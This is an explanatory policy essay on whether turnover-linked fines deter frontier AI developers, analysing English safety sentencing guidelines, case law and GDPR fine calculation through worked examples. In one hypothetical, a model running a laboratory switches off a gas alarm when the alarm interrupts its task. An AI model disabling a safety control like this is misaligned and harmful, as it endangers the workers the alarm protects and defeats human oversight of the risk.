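# Fines linked to turnover as a deterrent for AI developers

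## What an enforcement-only regime is and when a fine deters

A turnover-linked fine is a penalty whose size depends on the offending firm's turnover, meaning its total sales revenue in a financial year. English courts have used turnover to set organisations' fines for health and safety offences since 2016. The European Union uses percentages of turnover to cap fines under the GDPR, its data protection law, and the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Such fines matter most where a firm may act without prior approval. They now matter for AI policy because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly work under rules of that kind.

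### Acting first and answering later

Under an enforcement-only regime, a firm needs no prior approval. The authorities check its conduct when they can and punish it only for breaches. Under a permissioning regime, the firm needs the regulator's approval first. *Permissioning and licensing*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes activities that may start or continue only once HSE has given its consent, issued a licence or accepted the operator's written case that it can control the dangers. Offshore oil and gas installations need an accepted safety case, the largest chemical sites need a safety report, and firms that make explosives or strip asbestos need a licence. HSE reserves permissioning for work with significant hazards, such as a single event that could kill many people. If the regulator is slow or unsure, work that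 would have to wait under permissioning can go ahead under an enforcement-only regime.

Most British employers are subject to the general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to people outside the firm whom its work may put at risk. Neither section requires the employer to show anyone its arrangements before work begins.

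The duty depends on the phrase "reasonably practicable", whose meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its inspectors, gives two extreme cases. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The guide offers no formula for the cases in between. Inspectors mostly compare a firm with established good practice, and where a technology is too new to have any, they and the firm have to reason from the risk itself.

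In its principles for judging compliance, HSE tells inspectors to ignore a firm's size and finances, so a struggling firm and a rich one owe the same precautions. Size matters only when a court sets the fine. The principles also cite a 1993 ruling that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so a firm can break the law without hurting anybody.

Under a duty like this, the employer makes the safety decision alone, and it may go unchecked for years. HSE can stop dangerous work, but only if it knows about the danger. Otherwise the law influences the decision only through the consequences the firm expects later, including damages payable to injured people. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the legal pressures on AI developers into rules that apply beforehand, penalties for breaking them, and damages once harm has occurred.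 Damages require a victim who can trace the injury back to the firm. When a breach has created danger but no injury yet, deterrence depends mostly on the penalty, and since a company cannot go to prison, that mostly means a fine.

### The condition for deterrence

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when a penalty changes behaviour. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring them elsewhere. For a firm that cares only about average outcomes, this reduces to a short condition. The firm complies if

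$$p \times F \times d > g$$

where $p$ is the chance that it has to pay a fine for the breach, $F$ is the fine, $d$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects delay, and $g$ is what the firm gains from the breach. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Becker's own expression contains the probability and the punishment but no term for delay. The factor $d$ adds ordinary discounting: money that a firm pays in three years costs it less than money it pays today, because it can use the money in the meantime.

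Suppose a chemical firm can save £10 million by leaving out a safety system. The fine for doing so is £20 million, and the chance of being fined is one in four. The firm would pay about three years later, which at a return of 8% a year makes $d$ roughly 0.8. The expected penalty is 0.25 × £20 million × 0.8, or £4 million, so the firm does better by breaking the rule. To reverse this, the state would have to raise the fine above £50 million, or keep the fine and raise the chance of paying it above 62.5%. Making the firm pay immediately would not be enough, because the expected penalty would still be only £5 million. The value of $d$ also depends on the firm. For one that can earn 30% a year on its money, the same three-year delay reduces the value of the fine by more than half, and the expected penalty is about £2.3 million.

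Errors by the authorities weaken the condition further. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, consider both wrongful acquittals, which lower the cost of a breach, and wrongful convictions, which raise the cost of complying. Both errors reduce deterrence because they narrow the gap between the two costs. If each kind of error occurs in a tenth of the cases that the authorities pursue, the £4 million in the example falls to £3.2 million. Both errors are more likely under a standard that rests on judgement than under a speed limit, and they are probably most likely for a technology without settled good practice.

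In theory, the state can lower $p$ and raise $F$ while keeping the same deterrent effect. Inspectors and trials cost money, while a larger fine in a statute costs almost nothing, so Becker showed that for offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a very small chance of a very large fine. But he also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme. A risk-averse firm responds more to a larger fine than to a greater chance of paying one, while the reverse is true of a risk-seeking firm. Becker cited data on seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the stronger effect. Those felonies were crimes by individuals, such as robbery and car theft, so the finding is weak evidence about companies.

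### What the fine is for

The right size for $F$ depends on its purpose. Suppose the missing safety system leaves a 1% chance of an explosion that would do £4 billion of damage. The expected harm from the breach is then £40 million, compared with a saving of £10 million.

A fine meant to remove the gain from a breach must leave the firm, on average, no better off than if it had complied. Here that fine is £50 million, which is the £10 million saving divided by 0.2 (the chance of a fine times the discount for delay). The amount of harm does not affect this figure. If a court took back only the £10 million from the firms it caught, the breach would still be profitable, because three in four firms in breach would keep the money.

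If the purpose is to make the firm pay for the harm, the fine should be based on the size of that harm. Polinsky and Shavell's formula divides the harm by the probability of detection, which gives a fine of £200 million here after adjusting for delay. The firm then bears the expected harm to other people itself, so it breaks the rule only when its gain is greater than the harm. Economists count this as a merit of the formula, since it permits breaches that do more good than damage. British safety law is less permissive. A perfectly calibrated harm-based fine would lead the firm to spend up to £40 million to remove the danger, whereas the "reasonably practicable" standard can require it to spend more than the benefit, until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

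The harm-based figure also depends on whether the law penalises the risky act or the harm that results. Polinsky and Shavell compare a penalty for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a penalty for the spill after the tank ruptures. Either can deter in principle, but the penalty for the risky act can be much smaller, because it only has to match the expected harm. In the example, a penalty imposed only after the explosion would have to reach £4 billion even if detection were certain and payment immediate, and few firms could pay it. This supports duties like section 3, under which exposing people to a risk is itself an offence.

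If the purpose is to punish, the fine should reflect blame. A firm that hid a known fault deserves a heavier penalty than one that misjudged a difficult engineering question, even if both saved £10 million. The penalty also has to hurt, and the same sum hurts a large firm less than a small one. Neither the gain nor the harm determines the amount, and the fine in this example can't be set without knowing the firm's size.

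### Why the size of the firm comes in

A fine of £1 million is half a year's sales for a firm with an annual turnover of £2 million, and may well close it. A firm with a turnover of £10 billion takes in the same sum in less than an hour. Any fixed amount will therefore be ruinous for some firms or trivial for others. A percentage of turnover avoids this problem, which is a strong argument for it as a punishment.

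The case for linking fines to turnover is less obvious as an argument about deterrence, because the condition for deterrence does not include the firm's size. If a small firm and a very large one each save £500,000 by the same breach, with the same chance of being caught, the same fine should deter both. Becker concluded that fines should depend on the harm done and not directly on the offender's income. He was arguing against the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted a fine to take a set share of the offender's fortune. In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, Friedman (1981) asked whether the rich should pay higher fines. He treated both "punishment equal to the damage" and "enough punishment to deter" as special cases of a more general rule, under which the right penalty may be higher or lower than the damage.

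The deterrence case for scaling fines with turnover is that $g$ usually rises with a firm's size, because a large firm repeats a shortcut across more sites, products and customers. Turnover is then a rough proxy for the gain, and a regulator can read it from the accounts without having to reconstruct what the breach was worth. The proxy works only while gains from breaking the rules roughly keep pace with current sales. Scaling can also weaken deterrence. Becker observed in a footnote that the incentive to spend money on avoiding a given fine does not depend on the offender's income. When the fine grows with turnover, the incentive grows too, and a very large firm has good reason to spend heavily on lawyers, which can lower $p$ and lengthen the delay.

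### The rules for frontier developers in 2026

The EU and a few American states have binding rules for frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers them up to June 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, centre on a safety framework that the developer must write, publish and keep up to date. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has approved S.B. 315, which also requires outside evaluation. None of the duties CSIS describes under these laws requires a developer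 to wait for a regulator's approval.

Washington came close to considering permissioning in the spring of 2026, after the developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, described a process in which such models would be released only after they were proven safe. CSIS reports that the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access.

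The UK has no frontier AI act, and the government's September 2026 update on its AI work lists no bill for one. A developer with staff in Britain is still an employer, so sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, as worded, apply to it. A court would have to decide how far section 3 covers harm that a released model does to people outside the company.

A turnover-linked fine deters a frontier developer when $p \times F \times d$ exceeds $g$, where $F$ is a percentage of sales already made and $g$ is the value of reaching a new capability before rivals. $F$ depends on how courts and regulators calculate it from turnover, how close they come to the legal maximum, and ultimately what the firm can pay. $p$ depends on whether an outsider can detect and prove a breach inside an AI company, and $d$ on how long the investigation and appeals last. $g$ may be many times a year's sales.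 It rises when a firm believes a rival will take the same shortcut, and falls when a common rule holds every firm back at once.

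## How English courts set safety fines by turnover

Parliament set no upper limit on the fine for breaking section 2 or section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In practice, judges set the amount under the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015), which they must follow unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. The guideline applies to every organisation sentenced in England and Wales since 1 February 2016. It covers breaches of those two sections and of health and safety regulations, as well as corporate manslaughter and food hygiene offences. It has separate rules for individuals, who can go to prison for up to two years. The Council did not write it for AI, so a developer would come under it only if its work broke one of these laws, most plausibly by exposing people to a risk of injury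 or illness.

### Blame and risk

At step one the court decides how much the firm was to blame, rating its culpability at one of four levels. Culpability is very high if the firm broke the law deliberately or disregarded it flagrantly. It is high if the firm fell far short of the proper standard, for instance by ignoring employees' concerns, leaving out precautions standard in its industry, or letting a breach continue for a long time. It is medium if the firm had safety systems but did not follow them closely enough. It is low if the firm made significant but inadequate efforts, or had no warning of the danger.

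The court then grades the harm by the worst injury the breach could have caused and how likely that injury was, because creating a risk is itself the offence. Death, lifelong dependency on care and a much shortened life are level A, a substantial long-term impairment is level B, and everything else is level C. A high likelihood of level A harm puts the case in harm category 1, a medium likelihood in category 2 and a low likelihood in category 3. If the breach exposed a number of people or was a significant cause of actual harm, the court must then consider a higher figure. It can move the case up a category, or well up within the range of fines for the same category.

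The Court of Appeal's *BUPA Care Homes (BNH) Limited v Regina* (2019) illustrates the risk-based approach. A resident of an Essex nursing home died of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia that spreads through poorly maintained water systems. The trial judge found years of neglected maintenance, with warnings going back to 2012, and assessed culpability as high. She traced the death to a failure to flush the pipes after building work, not to this neglect. She still treated the risk as one of death, judged its likelihood low (category 3), and moved the case up to category 2 because the neglect had exposed many residents and staff.

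The highest level on this harm scale, Level A, covers everything from a single death to an accident that could kill thousands. A small chance of a very large disaster therefore starts in category 3, the same as a small chance of one fatal fall. The number of people exposed can raise the category, but a judge who wanted a fine in proportion to a disaster of that size would have to go outside the guideline's tables.

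### Turnover picks the table

Step two accounts for the size of the firm. Four tables, for micro, small, medium and large organisations, give a starting point and a range for every combination of culpability and harm. The figures below are for the worst combination, very high culpability and harm category 1. The last column is calculated from the table.

| Organisation | Turnover | Starting point | Range | Starting point as a share of turnover |
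|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | up to £2 million | £250,000 | £150,000 to £450,000 | 12.5% at £2 million |
| Small | £2 million to £10 million | £450,000 | £300,000 to £1.6 million | 22.5% at £2 million, 4.5% at £10 million |
| Medium | £10 million to £50 million | £1.6 million | £1 million to £4 million | 16% at £10 million, 3.2% at £50 million |
| Large | £50 million and over | £4 million | £2.6 million to £10 million | 8% at £50 million, 0.08% at £5 billion |

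The large band has no upper limit, so the fines in the tables stop rising with turnover once a firm is in it. A starting point of £4 million is 8% of a £50 million turnover but 0.08% of a £5 billion turnover. The top of the range, £10 million, falls from 20% to 0.2% of turnover. Keeping the 8% share at £5 billion would require a starting point of £400 million.

The share drops within the lower bands too, then jumps at the boundary. The starting point for a fine is £1.6 million for a firm with sales of £49 million and £4 million for one with sales of £50 million. HSE asked the Sentencing Council whether judges could reduce this jump by moving the starting point for a firm near the edge of its band. The Council replied in its consultation response, *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines* (2025), that the guideline's later steps were sufficient and that another formal adjustment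 would overcomplicate it.

The court then moves up or down from the starting point according to the circumstances. Recent relevant convictions, cutting costs at the expense of safety, hiding the breach and falsifying documents all count heavily against the firm. A clean record, prompt repairs and unusual co-operation with investigators count in its favour.

### Profit, gain and the discount for pleading guilty

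At step three the judge looks beyond turnover to the firm's finances as a whole. A thin profit margin can lower the fine and a wide one can raise it. The fine should be large enough for managers and shareholders to notice. Under the guideline, "it should not be cheaper to offend than to take the appropriate precautions", a test that resembles the condition for deterrence. To meet it, the court should normally add any quantifiable benefit from the breach, including avoided costs, to the figure from step two.

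The test is weaker than it sounds, because the guideline doesn't allow for the chance of escaping punishment. The chemical firm in the earlier example saves £10 million by leaving out a safety system. It has a one-in-four chance of being fined, and a three-year delay cuts the value of that fine by a fifth. For a large firm at the top of the scale, the fine would start at £4 million, and the judge would add the £10 million saved, making £14 million. If the firm pleads guilty early, a one-third reduction brings this down to about £9.3 million. Before the breach, the expected penalty is therefore 0.25 × £9.3 million × 0.8, or roughly £1.9 million, against a saving of £10 million. The rule nearly works for a firm that is certain to be caught, but a firm deciding whether to take the risk would still expect to save money by offending.

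The order of the steps makes this a little worse. The court includes the gain in the fine at step three and applies the guilty-plea discount at step six, so the discount also returns part of the gain to the offender. A judge who notices this can correct for it by setting a higher figure at step three.

At step three, the court must also consider whether the fine would put the firm out of business. Under the guideline, "in some bad cases this may be an acceptable consequence". The judge can instead allow payment in instalments, over several years if necessary. Instalments help the firm stay in business, but the delay also lowers the real cost of the fine.

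At step four, the judge considers how the fine would affect innocent people, such as staff, customers and users of the firm's services, as well as the local economy. The judge also considers whether the fine would leave the firm unable to compensate victims or fix its safety problems. Losses to shareholders and directors don't count at this step. Public bodies and charities should normally get a substantial reduction if they can show that the fine would significantly affect their services.

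At step five, the court can then reduce the fine if the firm has helped the prosecution. At step six, it reduces the fine for a guilty plea, normally by a third for an early plea and about 10% for a plea on the first day of trial. In *R v Nestle UK* (2021), a Court of Appeal case about an accident in which a conveyor belt crushed a worker's arm, the company had pleaded guilty on what would have been the first day of its trial. The trial judge had allowed 20% because prosecutors added the charge late, which reduced the fine from £800,000 to £640,000.

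The last three steps rarely change the fine much. The court considers orders to pay compensation or to repair the fault, checks that the total is fair if there are several offences, and gives its reasons.

### Firms too big for the tables

A company with a turnover of several billion pounds falls into the same "large" table as one that sells £50 million a year. The 2016 text had only one sentence on these much bigger companies. If an organisation's turnover "very greatly exceeds" the £50 million threshold, it "may be necessary" for the court to go outside the table's range to keep the fine proportionate. The text gave no figure for "very greatly" and no guidance on how far outside the range to go, so the Court of Appeal had to settle both questions case by case.

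The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Thames Water Utilities Ltd* (2015) concerned the guideline for environmental offences, which has a similar structure to the safety guideline. Thames Water, a utility with a turnover of £1.9 billion and profits of £346 million according to Kingsley Napley (2015), had let untreated sewage escape from a pumping station in 2012. The judges upheld a fine of £250,000, or about 0.013% of turnover, and said they would have upheld a very much higher one. They declined to set a turnover threshold of £150 million for very large organisations because it is usually obvious whether a firm is one. They also rejected the trial judge's multiplication of the table figures, which Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal supports major increases in environmental fines* (2015) describes as "mechanistic".

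In the same judgment, the court said that where a very large company has deliberately caused the most serious harm, judges should consider its profit as well as its turnover. The right fine may then be a substantial share of a year's pre-tax profit, up to all of it. For Thames Water, that would have meant hundreds of millions of pounds. But the court was describing the worst kind of case, and the fine under appeal was £250,000.

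Later safety cases have stayed much closer to the tables. *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017) concerned a self-employed contractor who died after an overhead conveyor knocked over the platform he was working on. Culpability and the likelihood of harm were both low, which gives a starting point of £35,000 for a firm with a turnover of £50 million. The Court of Appeal raised this to about £250,000 because a man had died, then to £500,000 because Whirlpool's turnover was about £700 million. It took off £50,000 for the company's good record and a third of the remainder for its guilty plea, replacing the trial judge's fine of £700,000 with one of £300,000.

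Whirlpool had lost £165 million in its latest year, but that did not lower the fine. The loss came from two exceptional items, the underlying business was profitable, and directors' pay had not suffered. The court noted that a company with a consistent history of losses would probably get different treatment.

The judges also refused to let the fine rise in proportion to turnover, citing the case of Tata Steel UK, which had a turnover of about £4 billion. The Court of Appeal (2017) had dealt with two accidents at the company earlier the same year. The trial judge had allowed for its size by moving up one harm category, which raised the starting point for the fine from £1.1 million to £2.4 million, and the appeal judges approved.

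Places for People Homes, a not-for-profit landlord, exposed its grounds staff for five years to vibrating tools that cause lasting injury, and five workers were hurt. Bridges (2021), in *Legal spotlight*, reports that the court hearing its appeal held that a doubling for the landlord's size, from £1 million to £2 million, was not unreasonable. Judging by the other cases, such doubling seems to be common practice.

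| Company | Turnover | Multiple of the £50 million threshold | Figure before allowing for size | Figure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places for People Homes | £298 million | 6 | £1 million | £2 million |
| Whirlpool | about £700 million | 14 | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Nestlé UK | about £1.7 billion | 33 | £500,000 | £1 million |
| Tata Steel UK | about £4 billion | 80 | £1.1 million | £2.4 million |

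Nestlé's increase also took account of an earlier conviction after a fatal accident, so the part due to size alone was smaller. The sample is only four cases, which differ in many other ways. Even so, turnover rises about thirteenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the allowance for size barely increases. If a court doubled the £4 million starting point for a firm with a turnover of £5 billion, the result would be 0.16% of turnover, compared with 8% for a firm at the threshold.

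Courts have imposed higher fines on even larger firms. In 2021 Birmingham magistrates fined Tesco £7.5 million for selling unsafe food, under the guideline's food section. The fine was 0.015% of Tesco's turnover of about £50 billion. The barrister Ian Thomas (2025) recounts that the judge thought the guideline needed another table for companies of this size.

### The amendment of 1 June 2025

The Environment Agency, which prosecutes polluters in England, asked the Sentencing Council for more and clearer guidance on very large organisations, and the environment secretary backed the request. The Council agreed that judges should not have to search the case law every time they sentenced a very large company. It consulted on a longer passage, and the final version took effect on 1 June 2025.

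During the consultation the Agency objected to the words "may be necessary" because they implied that a court should begin with the range for large companies, whereas the Court of Appeal had held in the Places for People case that those ranges do not apply to very large ones. As an example, the Agency said that a £5 million fine affects a company with a turnover of £200 million (2.5% of turnover) considerably more than one with a turnover of £4 billion (0.125%). HSE wanted much the same change, with courts told to consider sentences *exceeding* those for large companies.

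Defence lawyers took the opposite view. The Health and Safety Lawyers' Association called turnover a "blunt instrument" and asked the Council to say that going beyond the range is not automatic. It pointed out that the court in Whirlpool had started from the figures for a large company and adjusted them. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland had asked solicitors and barristers about their experience, and reported that courts varied greatly in how they decided which firms were very large. It warned of "wildly differing" fines if the guidance stayed vague. Several respondents wanted a threshold in pounds. The Criminal Bar Association answered that any threshold would only move the problem, since some firms would always be far above it.

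The Council partly accepted both sides' arguments. Since June 2025 the text has read "courts should consider fines outside the range for large companies", which could in principle mean below the range as well as above it. The passage now repeats the case law that there is no precise level at which an organisation becomes very large, and that no mathematical formula applied to the large-company figures will produce the right sentence. It also ties the fine more closely to the seriousness of the offence, but contains no new table and no percentage.

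It is disputed whether this changes anything, and Thomas sets out both sides. "Should consider" is closer to an instruction than "may be necessary", and it makes it easier for judges to justify much higher fines. But the Places for People ruling had already freed courts from the ranges, and the Council's stated aim was to write existing case law into the guideline. Thomas expects any upward trend to be hard to identify, because every sentence depends so much on its own facts.

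The amendment will probably change little. Judges already had the power to go outside the guideline's range, and they had used it. Fines stayed low because judges refused to multiply by turnover, and the amendment has made that refusal part of the guideline. A court could now fine a multi-billion-pound firm in proportion to its size with less fear of an appeal, but it does not have to, and the precedents the firm's lawyers would cite all point to roughly a doubling.

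### Whose turnover counts

These rules apply to the defendant company's turnover, and the court normally looks only at that company's accounts. It can take a linked organisation's resources into account only in exceptional cases, where someone shows that they are available and can properly be counted.

The appeal judges have read that exception narrowly. NPS London, a property consultancy with a turnover of £5 million to £6 million, belonged mostly to a company with a turnover of £125 million, so the trial judge used the table for large organisations. The Court of Appeal held that the offender's own turnover determines the table, because a company is a separate legal person from its owners and their money is not its own. The fine fell from £370,000 to £50,000, according to Birketts' *Clarity on sentencing linked organisations in health and safety*.

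Bupa's nursing home company also had its fine cut on appeal, by a larger amount. Its own turnover was £77 million in 2015 and £89 million in 2016, while the group's revenue was more than £11 billion. The trial judge arrived at £2.25 million using the subsidiary's own figures, doubled that to £4.5 million, partly because of the group's size, and took off a third for the guilty plea. The Court of Appeal removed the doubling, which reduced the fine from £3 million to £1.5 million.

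A parent company's wealth can still count against a subsidiary. Tata Steel UK was making heavy losses and stayed in business only because its parent supported it, so the court declined to reduce its fine for those losses. Tingle (2019), a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, read the Bupa judgment as strongly reasserting that courts should not look behind the separate company when they sentence it. The judges did leave room for an exception where a group had deliberately used a subsidiary to keep its liability down.

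The British subsidiary of a US frontier developer might be a research office or a sales company. The tables would apply to what that subsidiary earns in its own name, which could be a small fraction of the group's sales. If an office's income comes from payments by its parent, its turnover would depend mainly on how the group arranges its internal contracts. EU law can instead count the turnover of the whole group.

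Prosecutors can respond by charging the parent as well. They did so in the Bupa case, blaming the parent for the management failures behind the neglect. They dropped that charge after the subsidiary conceded that its parent's finances could count at sentencing, but the appeal court gave them no benefit from the concession. To convict a foreign parent, prosecutors would have to prove that it had broken its own duty under British law, which is harder when the decisions were made abroad.

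### A developer in the dock

Suppose a British company that trains frontier models has a turnover of £5 billion. It lets a new model run the equipment in its chemistry laboratory, where thirty technicians work. The company's engineers have reported twice that the model switches off a gas alarm when the alarm interrupts a task. Fixing this and testing the result would cost £20 million and delay a launch, so managers put it off. An HSE inspector finds out before anyone is hurt, and the company pleads guilty at once to breaking section 2. The calculation that follows uses invented figures and the steps in the guideline.

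At step one the prosecution would argue for very high culpability, because managers knew of the danger and carried on. The defence would argue for medium culpability, because the company had safety systems and the industry has no recognised standard for letting a model run a laboratory. Much of the evidence would be the company's own test reports. Suppose the judge accepts the prosecution's view. The harm risked is death, which is level A. If the judge thinks the likelihood of that harm was medium, the case is in category 2, and the thirty people exposed move it up to category 1. Likelihood would be the hardest question, because there is no record of past accidents. A finding of low likelihood would put the case in category 2 after the same move, with a starting point of £2 million.

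At step two, category 1 gives a starting point of £4 million. Because the company is a very large organisation, a judge following the appeal cases might double that to £8 million. Putting a launch ahead of safety raises it to, say, £10 million, and a clean record and quick repairs bring it down to £9 million.

The judge adds the avoided cost at step three, which takes the figure to £29 million. The company also gained by launching ahead of its rivals, but the guideline refers to "quantifiable" benefit, so the judge would probably leave this gain out unless somebody could put a credible number on it. If the company makes losses every year, its lawyers would ask for a reduction, but the judge could refuse because it holds large reserves and pays its directors well. The judge could not use the Thames Water yardstick, a fine of up to a year's profit, because the company would have no profit.

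Steps four and five change nothing, because the fine threatens no jobs or customers and the company has not helped prosecute anybody else. At step six the early guilty plea reduces the fine by a third, to £19.3 million. At step seven the judge might order the company to repair the alarm system, but there is no injured person to compensate. There is no second offence to consider at step eight, and the judge then gives reasons for the sentence.

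After the discount, the fine is 0.39% of turnover, or about a day and a half of sales. Most of it takes back the money the company saved by skipping the precautions. The punitive part is £9 million before the discount and £6 million after it, or 0.12% of turnover. The total is slightly less than the £20 million that the precautions would have cost, so the fine fails the guideline's test even though the company was caught and convicted. To pass, the fine would have to be above £30 million before the discount.

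Suppose the laboratory belongs to the British subsidiary of an American developer, with a turnover of £40 million of its own and £5 billion for the group. The court would use the table for medium organisations, which starts at £1.6 million, and would make no adjustment for a very large organisation. The same adjustments for the circumstances give £1.8 million. If the parent would have paid for the testing, the subsidiary saved little, and the judge might have nothing to add at step three. After the discount the fine is £1.2 million. The subsidiary would feel a fine of 3% of its turnover, but this is only 0.024% of the turnover of the group, which decided when to launch.

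## How the GDPR and the EU AI Act set fines by turnover

EU legislation uses turnover mainly to set the cap, the highest fine that a regulator may impose. The cap is up to 4% of a firm's worldwide turnover under the GDPR and up to 7% under the AI Act, but neither law sets a minimum or a starting figure. Under the GDPR, a regulator could fine a firm with sales of €5 billion as much as €200 million, or as little as €20,000. English courts instead use turnover to choose a starting figure, and Parliament has set no maximum.

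A starting point gives a firm some idea of what an ordinary conviction will cost. A cap gives it only the worst case, and the fine it should expect is lower, perhaps much lower. The cap also limits the gains that a fine can deter. Even if the regulator imposed the maximum every time, a firm would still profit from any breach worth more than

$$g_{\max} = p \times d \times c \times T$$

where $T$ is turnover, $c$ is the cap as a share of turnover, and $p$ and $d$ are the chance of a fine and the discount for delay, as before. With the one-in-four chance and three-year delay of the earlier example, a 3% cap can deter gains of up to 0.6% of a year's turnover, or about two days' sales. An English court can in principle add the whole gain to the fine, however large it is. A regulator working under a cap runs out of room when the breach was most profitable.

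### The GDPR's two tiers

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two tiers of maximum fines. For breaches of a firm's organisational duties, such as keeping data secure or reporting a leak, the cap is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The cap doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the law's basic principles and of people's rights, such as using data without a legal basis or failing to show people what the firm holds on them. The higher tier also covers disobeying a regulator's order. In both tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million.

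Regulators must weigh eleven factors when they set a fine. Some concern the breach: its nature, gravity and duration, the kinds of data involved, and whether it was intentional or negligent. Others concern the firm's conduct, including the safeguards it had in place, its earlier breaches, and whether it tried to limit the damage and co-operated. Regulators also consider how they learned of the breach, whether the firm obeyed earlier orders, and whether it followed an approved code of conduct. The last factor is open-ended and includes any money the firm made or saved through the breach. Turnover isn't one of the eleven factors, but it affects the fine through the cap and through a general requirement that every fine be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

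### From the cap to a figure

National data protection authorities impose these fines using *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, adopted the guidelines so that they would all calculate from similar starting points. The outcomes can still differ, and an authority doesn't have to disclose its exact starting amount or how much each factor added or removed.

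At step one, the authority decides whether there was one course of conduct or several. If a set of linked operations breaks several rules, the total fine can't exceed the cap for the most serious breach. The EDPB gives the example of a data broker that collects shopping histories without a legal basis, leaves the project out of its records and ignores requests from the people concerned, all of which counts as one course of conduct with one cap. Unrelated breaches get separate fines with separate caps, so a firm with several of them could pay more than 4% of its turnover in total.

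Step two sets a starting amount, which is 0 to 10% of the cap for a breach of low seriousness, 10 to 20% for medium and 20 to 100% for high. In the EDPB's illustrations, the breach is high for a telephone company that passed on the numbers of its 4 million customers for marketing, against the advice of its own data protection officer. It is medium for a hospital whose staff could still open patient files from their former departments, and low for an online shop that answered 5% of requests for personal data up to three months late.

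The authority can then reduce the starting amount for smaller firms. For a firm with a turnover of €2 million or less, it may use only 0.2% to 0.4% of that amount, according to The National Law Review. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB issues final guidelines on the calculation of administrative fines* reports a range of 15% to 50% for a turnover between €100 million and €250 million. The range is 40% to 100% between €250 million and €500 million. Larger firms get no reduction, because their cap already rises with turnover.

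For a large firm, the starting point for a fine is also calculated from the cap. A highly serious breach in the upper tier starts at no less than 20% of 4%, or 0.8% of turnover, and that minimum share stays the same however large the firm becomes. Doubling the English guideline's highest starting point for a firm with a turnover of £5 billion gives 0.16% of turnover. Because the EU method uses a percentage cap, it keeps pace with the size of very large firms much better than the English tables do.

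In step three, the authority adjusts the fine for the remaining factors. In the EDPB's hypothetical examples, a sports club's fine rises from €2 million to €2.6 million because it used facial recognition at its entrance two years after being fined for using fingerprint scanners. A car rental platform's fine falls from €260,000 to €225,000 because it helped customers replace their identity documents after a leak. A credit rating agency's fine rises from €100,000 to €130,000 to offset the profit it made by charging people for access to their own data. The EDPB warns authorities not to treat these percentages as precedents. Like an English court, the authority adds the gain from the breach without increasing it to account for the chance that an offender escapes a fine.

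At step four the authority checks the result against the cap. At step five it assesses whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can raise or lower it as long as it stays below the cap.

### A worked calculation

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €5 billion trains a model on its users' private conversations for a year. It has no legal basis for this, its data protection officer advised against it, and it did not tell the users. The calculation follows the EDPB's steps, using invented figures.

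| Step | Decision | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conduct | Linked operations, so a single cap of 4% of turnover | cap of €200 million |
| 2. Starting amount | High seriousness, set at 30% of the cap, with no reduction for size | €60 million |
| 3. Adjustments | 30% more for a similar breach two years earlier | €78 million |
| | 10% less for helping users to remove their data | €70.2 million |
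| | €20 million added for the cost of licensed data that the developer avoided | €90.2 million |
| 4. Cap | Below €200 million | €90.2 million |
| 5. Final check | No change | €90.2 million |

The fine is 1.8% of turnover. The amount depends almost entirely on the 30% used at step two, which is a matter of judgement. With the same adjustments, a starting amount of 20%, the bottom of the range for serious breaches, gives a fine of €66.8 million, and one at the top of the range takes the fine to the €200 million cap. Even a developer that knew every fact of its own case could therefore predict its fine only to within a factor of three.

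The cap matters once the gain is large. If the developer had avoided €300 million of costs, the authority could fine it only €200 million. Even after paying the maximum fine, the developer would be €100 million better off for breaking the law.

### Whose turnover counts

The GDPR applies its percentages to the turnover of the "undertaking", a term from EU competition law for an economic unit that may contain many companies. English appeal judges, by contrast, normally look only at the defendant company's accounts. A subsidiary belongs to the same undertaking as its parent if the parent has decisive influence over its market behaviour. If the parent owns all of the subsidiary, the law presumes that influence unless the parent disproves it. The EDPB notes that the parent need not have had any influence over the data processing that broke the law.

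In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a 2023 ruling about a German property company, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified that the concept of an "undertaking" affects only the amount of a GDPR fine, not whether a regulator can impose one. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the company more than €14 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court ended the case because the authority had not attributed the breach to an identified person, as German law required. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow this condition, so a regulator can fine a company directly.

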